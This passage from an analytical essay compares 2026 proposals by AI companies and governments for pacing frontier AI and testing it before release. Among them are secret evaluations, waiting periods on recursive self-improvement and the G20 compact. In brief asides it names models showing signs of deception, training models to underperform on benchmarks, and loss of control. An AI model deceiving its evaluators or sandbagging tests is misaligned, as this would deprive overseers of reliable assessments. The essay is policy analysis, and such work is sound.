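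The evidence does not cover the final stage, though. OpenAI stopped to fix a faulty network setting, knew what would count as fixed, and had strong reasons of its own to act after a public scandal. It lost weeks in a race where the American companies are a few months apart. The pause that Hassabis has imagined would last much longer, perhaps a decade or two, to give people time to understand AGI. A company that waited that long alone really would lose the race.

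### Is it cheap to ask everyone to stop?

Critics suspect that company leaders ask for collective action because asking requires no sacrifice, or because the action would benefit them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slower pace while Anthropic was winning. The company had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf adds that Amodei was very concerned about the danger, but not enough to delay the share sale. Trent writes that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed with Amodei within hours.

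OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence has met the same suspicion. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Altman and Brockman did leave out where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that crossed it.

The moat argument has some force. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead, and investors may value a lead that lasts. But this explains the leader's enthusiasm better than its competitors'. In September OpenAI had reason to dislike any arrangement that kept the companies in their current order, yet Altman welcomed Amodei's essay. He may have done so because agreeing did not commit OpenAI to anything.

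Another reply is that a proposal can be both self-serving and correct. Karpf himself agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. He objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei takes bank inspectors as a model, but Karpf argues that they are effective only because the state can impose serious penalties. That is an argument for government enforcement, and it would apply even if every executive were sincere.

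Defenders can also say that a conditional offer is sensible in an assurance game, where a company that waits alone gets the worst result. But an insincere company would make the same offer. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player's promise to cooperate proves little if players want the other side to cooperate whatever they plan to do themselves. In the two-company example, at a risk of 50 per cent, a company that has secretly decided to race gets 50 points if its rival waits and 30 if it doesn't, so it too has reason to say "I will wait if you will."

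A company gives more convincing evidence that it does not intend to race when it does something that would put a racing company at a disadvantage. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is an example, as is OpenAI's decision to switch off its best models, although the accident makes OpenAI's motives harder to judge. Google gave up nothing when Hassabis spoke about a pause and a CERN-like collaboration.

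Amodei argues that going first can even benefit a company. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top". In the first table, such advantages would have to be worth more than 36 points to make waiting the better choice whatever B did. Recruits and goodwill might make up for publishing a safety report or delaying six weeks, but hardly for losing AGI.

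A company could still begin with a delay short enough to risk and see who matches it. If Anthropic delayed by six weeks and OpenAI then did the same, neither would have fallen behind the other, and each would have more reason to trust the other with a longer delay. By Amodei's figures, the American companies could repeat this several times before Chinese developers caught up. But they would have to say in advance what they were doing, and Anthropic did not offer its delay to anyone as something to match.

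## What have the companies put forward in 2026 instead?

In 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all published plans for governing advanced AI under which the companies would keep building it separately. Hassabis wants an American standards body to test models before release. Amodei wants a federal regulator and a legal limit on how quickly AI can help build its successors. Altman wants shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. The three companies are also setting up their own standards body, and Britain hopes to broker an agreement in the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

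### The standards body Hassabis proposed in July

Hassabis took his model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI body would similarly sit between the companies and the government. It would need a lot of money for expert staff and computing power, most of it probably from the industry. Axios reported that a majority of the board would be independent, and that its members would include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and representatives of companies, government and open-source developers.

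The process would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold for each. A model that meets the thresholds is "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. The body encourages these laboratories to publish technical details of their models, protect their computers, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.
3. Up to 30 days before releasing a model, a laboratory voluntarily hands it over for review. The body tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and the US National Labs help with the tests that concern national security.
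4. Once the tests have proved reliable, they become compulsory, and a model has to pass before anyone can deploy it in the American market.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the Frontier Labs.

At first the companies would help design the tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so developers could not train their models to pass. It would replace outdated tests often, perhaps every three months to begin with.

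President Trump had already signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for 30 days of review, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a June article in Bloomberg Government by a Republican and a Democrat in Congress. Hassabis's main additions were a permanent institution with its own experts and a route to compulsory testing.

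The companies had a practical reason to want both. In June the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". A company can plan around a 30-day review much more easily than around a sudden ban, so it might support the standards body for purely commercial reasons, which would not apply to a CERN-like final stage.

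The thresholds could exempt dangerous models. Hassabis wants them to keep pace with AI's abilities, and models below them would be exempt. He also warned Axios that within 18 months open-source models could have the dangerous hacking skills of today's models, along with far graver biological and nuclear ones. If the body raised its thresholds whenever the best models improved, a model like that might no longer count as frontier, though it would be just as dangerous. Fixed thresholds for particular dangers would prevent this.

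A bigger problem for the last stage of building AGI is that the tests come just before release. A company could build AGI, use it privately for months to design something better, and submit it for testing only before selling it. A Chinese developer with no American customers would not have to submit its models at all.

The slowdown could also cover private work, but Hassabis gives it only part of a sentence. He does not explain what would trigger it, how long it could last or whether a laboratory could refuse. The omission is serious because he thinks the technical risks are solvable "only if we give ourselves the time and space", and that the field is not doing so. Thirty days per model adds little time, so most of the time needed would have to come from the slowdown.

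Hassabis does not mention CERN in the essay. He comes closest near the end, where he calls for rigorous scientific methods and for "bringing the best minds together to work on the challenges we face". He had described the final steps to AGI in much the same words in Davos six months earlier. In the July essay, however, he does not propose a laboratory where they would work. The only outside experts with a definite job would be those who run the standards body or write its tests. Other countries would not be founders, though he hopes that an American start will lead them to agree on shared standards.

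The body could still be useful to a joint project, because an organisation with secret tests and access to every leading model could be better able than any one company to judge when the last stage of building AGI had begun. Hassabis has not suggested giving it this task.

### Altman's forum and Amodei's regulator

Amodei called in June for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, and in July Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States. Constantin (2026) points out in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the three leaders' plans had a lot in common. All three wanted independent outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, and a single body to set standards, certify companies that met them and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They also wanted the United States to lead.

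They differed over how much power to give the US government. Amodei would make testing compulsory from the start for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A qualified third party would examine four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release only because of these risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

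The test for automated research makes this plan more relevant to the final stage than a general safety check would be, because AI may well do much of the research in the last steps to AGI. But the plan's reliance on computing power now looks like a weakness. Kaplan has since disclosed how little computing power some of Anthropic's best models needed, so a threshold that seemed low enough in June might miss a dangerous model. Hassabis's benchmarks would measure ability directly, but a company could train a model to do badly on them.

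OpenAI had published its own framework eight days before Anthropic's. OpenAI's framework covered preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law, in far more detail than how to measure AI's abilities, where to set the thresholds or who would do the assessing, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Policymakers would have to fill in much of what was missing. If Congress adopted preemption first, OpenAI could escape state laws such as California's well before federal testers were ready to take over.

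On 23 July, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting) with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill came out of a 269-page draft that had appeared seven weeks earlier. It does not seem to have become law by the end of November, because Amodei was then still outlining what federal legislation should contain.

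### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

While Congress worked, the companies took up Hassabis's idea themselves. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on companies to coordinate their testing. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed the work and traced it to Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

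The companies had wanted federal oversight, as Hassabis had. But a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and they decided to go ahead without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* broke this news on 24 September, citing people familiar with the plan. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the group's tentative name and reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not explained how it would enforce any of this.

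In September they were considering several well-known people for chief executive, and hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early 2027. As of early December, they do not appear to have announced a launch. Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted his version running before the end of the year.

Without government involvement, the comparison with FINRA largely fails. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. An AI company could leave the Standards Authority and keep selling its models. Meta and xAI are not among the three founders, so they are already outside it.

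The lack of federal oversight also makes it legally risky for the authority to coordinate a slowdown. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let the exchange's members fix their commissions, which competition law would normally forbid, because the SEC supervised the rates. In 1963 it had ruled against the same exchange for making its members cut their private telephone lines to an outside dealer, an order the SEC had no power to review. A standards body under a federal supervisor might therefore be able to arrange a slowdown that a purely private one could not. Coordinating a slowdown would do more to restrain the race than any other power Hassabis proposed, and it may be the hardest for the companies to keep in a body they run themselves.

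Critics also doubt that an industry can regulate itself. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised it too. The authority would have a conflict of interest if the three companies paid for it, chose its chief executive and relied on it to certify their auditors. The independent board majority that Hassabis wanted would help only if the companies could not replace members whose decisions they disliked.

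A private body could still be of some use. If companies reported accidents in the same format, each could learn from the others' mistakes, and regulators would later have standards to adopt that had already been tested. A company could even make the standards enforceable by writing them into its California safety framework, for as long as it chose to keep them there.

### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

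OpenAI and Anthropic both published new proposals on 30 November. Altman and Brockman wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in control of the future. They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people.

They propose that AI companies agree on a series of limits. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin reports that the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing. OpenAI suggests perplexity as a common measure of progress.

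In their 2023 post, OpenAI's leaders suggested limiting how much AI improves each year. The new limits apply to how capable AI is, so a company could reach a limit as fast as it liked but would then have to wait there. An equal slowdown would preserve the leader's advantage, but if the leader had to wait while it worked on safeguards, the companies behind it could catch up. This makes OpenAI's plan harder to criticize for protecting whoever is ahead, although a leader that also had the best safeguards could keep its lead.

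A limit relative to people is harder to define. A person with a good AI assistant can already do things that nobody could do alone. If the companies counted this as human ability, every better assistant would raise the limit on the next one. To prevent this, they would have to measure people without AI, or at least with a fixed version of it.

The limits also might not affect the final stage of building AGI. Altman thinks the world has more or less passed AGI, and the essay is about superintelligence. If the first limit turned out to be above AGI as Hassabis defines it, the companies could race to AGI without breaking the agreement. A strict test of whether people can monitor AI might stop them earlier, because models could become hard to monitor before they had every ability of the human brain.

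Altman and Brockman also write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future, and that every frontier company should be willing to promise the same. This goes further than anything in Hassabis's July essay, because it accepts that not building the technology might be the right outcome. But they don't say who would decide that control was at risk. They also think society has to determine how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't propose how. Hassabis wanted philosophers, economists and social scientists to work on a similar question alongside the engineers in the final stage.

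### Amodei's waiting period

In September Amodei proposed three steps to slow AI down. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and the United States would seek an agreement with China. In his second essay, Amodei listed five principles for American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier more generally.

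The speed limit is the most original part. When a company finished a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait before using the model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Evaluators could use the wait to look for problems in the model before it passed them on to the next one.

A 60-day wait would slow progress most when AI was advancing fastest. Suppose each model took six months to build its successor. The wait would lengthen each generation by about a third. Now suppose AI had become so good at research that it needed only ten days. A company could go through 36 generations in a year without the wait, but only about five with it, because each would take 70 days. A rule that is a small burden on companies today could therefore hold back a sudden burst of self-improvement. In practice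 the effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

Anthropic has promised to try a shorter version without waiting for a law. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. In the ten-day example, that would still allow about 15 generations a year.

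The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait beginning in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI that could do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. For Anthropic's 14-day wait, the estimates are two weeks and four weeks respectively, provided the company kept to the rule throughout. By the same modelling, the six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run, which did not stop its other research, puts off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

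These figures are very uncertain. The estimate for the legal waiting period is also generous, because Lifland assumes the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Even with Lifland's assumption, the gain of two months is far less than the extra decade or two that Hassabis had in mind.

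Lifland mainly disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety needs. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. If that is right, an agreement with China is probably essential, but Amodei says little about one in his November essay. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

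Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely. Constantin said in July that Amodei had urged a coordinated pause. His position may have hardened since then, or he may object only to a pause that others do not join.

His proposed law would let the government block a company from training a frontier model, or from using it internally, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This would close the gap in Hassabis's plan, under which a company could use AGI privately before anyone outside had tested it. Lifland supports the power but doubts that officials could avoid disputed judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is too weak. The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research. A regulator could apply such a cap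 without proving that a particular model was dangerous.

The embedded evaluators are the part of the plans closest to what Hassabis wanted in 2022, when he imagined outside mathematicians examining an unfinished system close to AGI. They would have roughly the same access as employees and could study how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. But they would check one company's safety work and report on it, rather than bring its best methods to a common laboratory.

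Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through negligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both points but is much less impressed by Anthropic's "race to the top". He thinks the safety practices Anthropic wants others to copy are still "woefully inadequate", so the gain from spreading them does not justify speeding up the race to build AI.

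### Britain's Manchester Compact

Governments outside the United States and China have little part in most of these plans. Stan notes that 21 countries and the European Union called on 22 September for international oversight of frontier AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham, Britain's prime minister, was by then planning to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global agreement, and was presenting Britain as an honest broker.

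Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, the day the two companies' essays came out. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

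Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to the companies. He spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before the committee hearing and intended to speak to Altman soon afterwards.

The institute told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But none of the four guardrails limits how fast companies may develop AI, so a company that reported every incident and admitted independent experts could still race to AGI.

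The compact's main advantage is that the G20 includes both the United States and China, along with India, Brazil, South Africa and others that have no leading AI company. But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding, so any member could weaken the text or ignore it later. The American government has rejected centralised international control of AI, though it might find common standards easier to accept, particularly if each country enforced them itself.

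Governments could also use the G20 talks to agree in advance on the terms of a joint project, though Burnham has not proposed this. If they reached a deal in 2027, they would have at most about two years to act on it before AGI arrives, according to Hassabis's latest forecast.

### The plans beside a CERN-like final stage

The main aims of Hassabis's proposed CERN-like final stage are for scientists to take the last steps carefully, share what they know, include people from many countries and fields, and stop racing each other. Most of the 2026 plans would make companies take more care, but none would require them to share the methods they use to make AI more capable.

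| Plan | Care | Shared knowledge | Wide participation | An end to the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's regulator (June) | Compulsory tests; government can block release | Incident reports | American government and approved testers | No |
| Hassabis's standards body (July) | Tests before release, voluntary at first | Common tests and technical details of models | Independent experts; other countries may follow later | Only if it coordinates a slowdown |
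| Altman's forum (July) | Outside tests before release | Common standards | Several countries, led by the United States | No |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Common testing standards; enforcement undecided | Incident reports | Three American companies | No |
| Altman and Brockman's limits (November) | Safeguards before each new limit | A common measure of progress | AI companies; no stated way for the public to decide | Pauses it at each limit, if all the companies agree |
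| Amodei's proposed law (November) | Waiting period, evaluators and power to block training | Evaluators see inside companies; rivals do not | American government and outside evaluators | Slows it in the United States |
| Manchester Compact (planned for 2027) | Human control and independent checks | Information about risks and incidents | G20 governments, including the United States and China | No |
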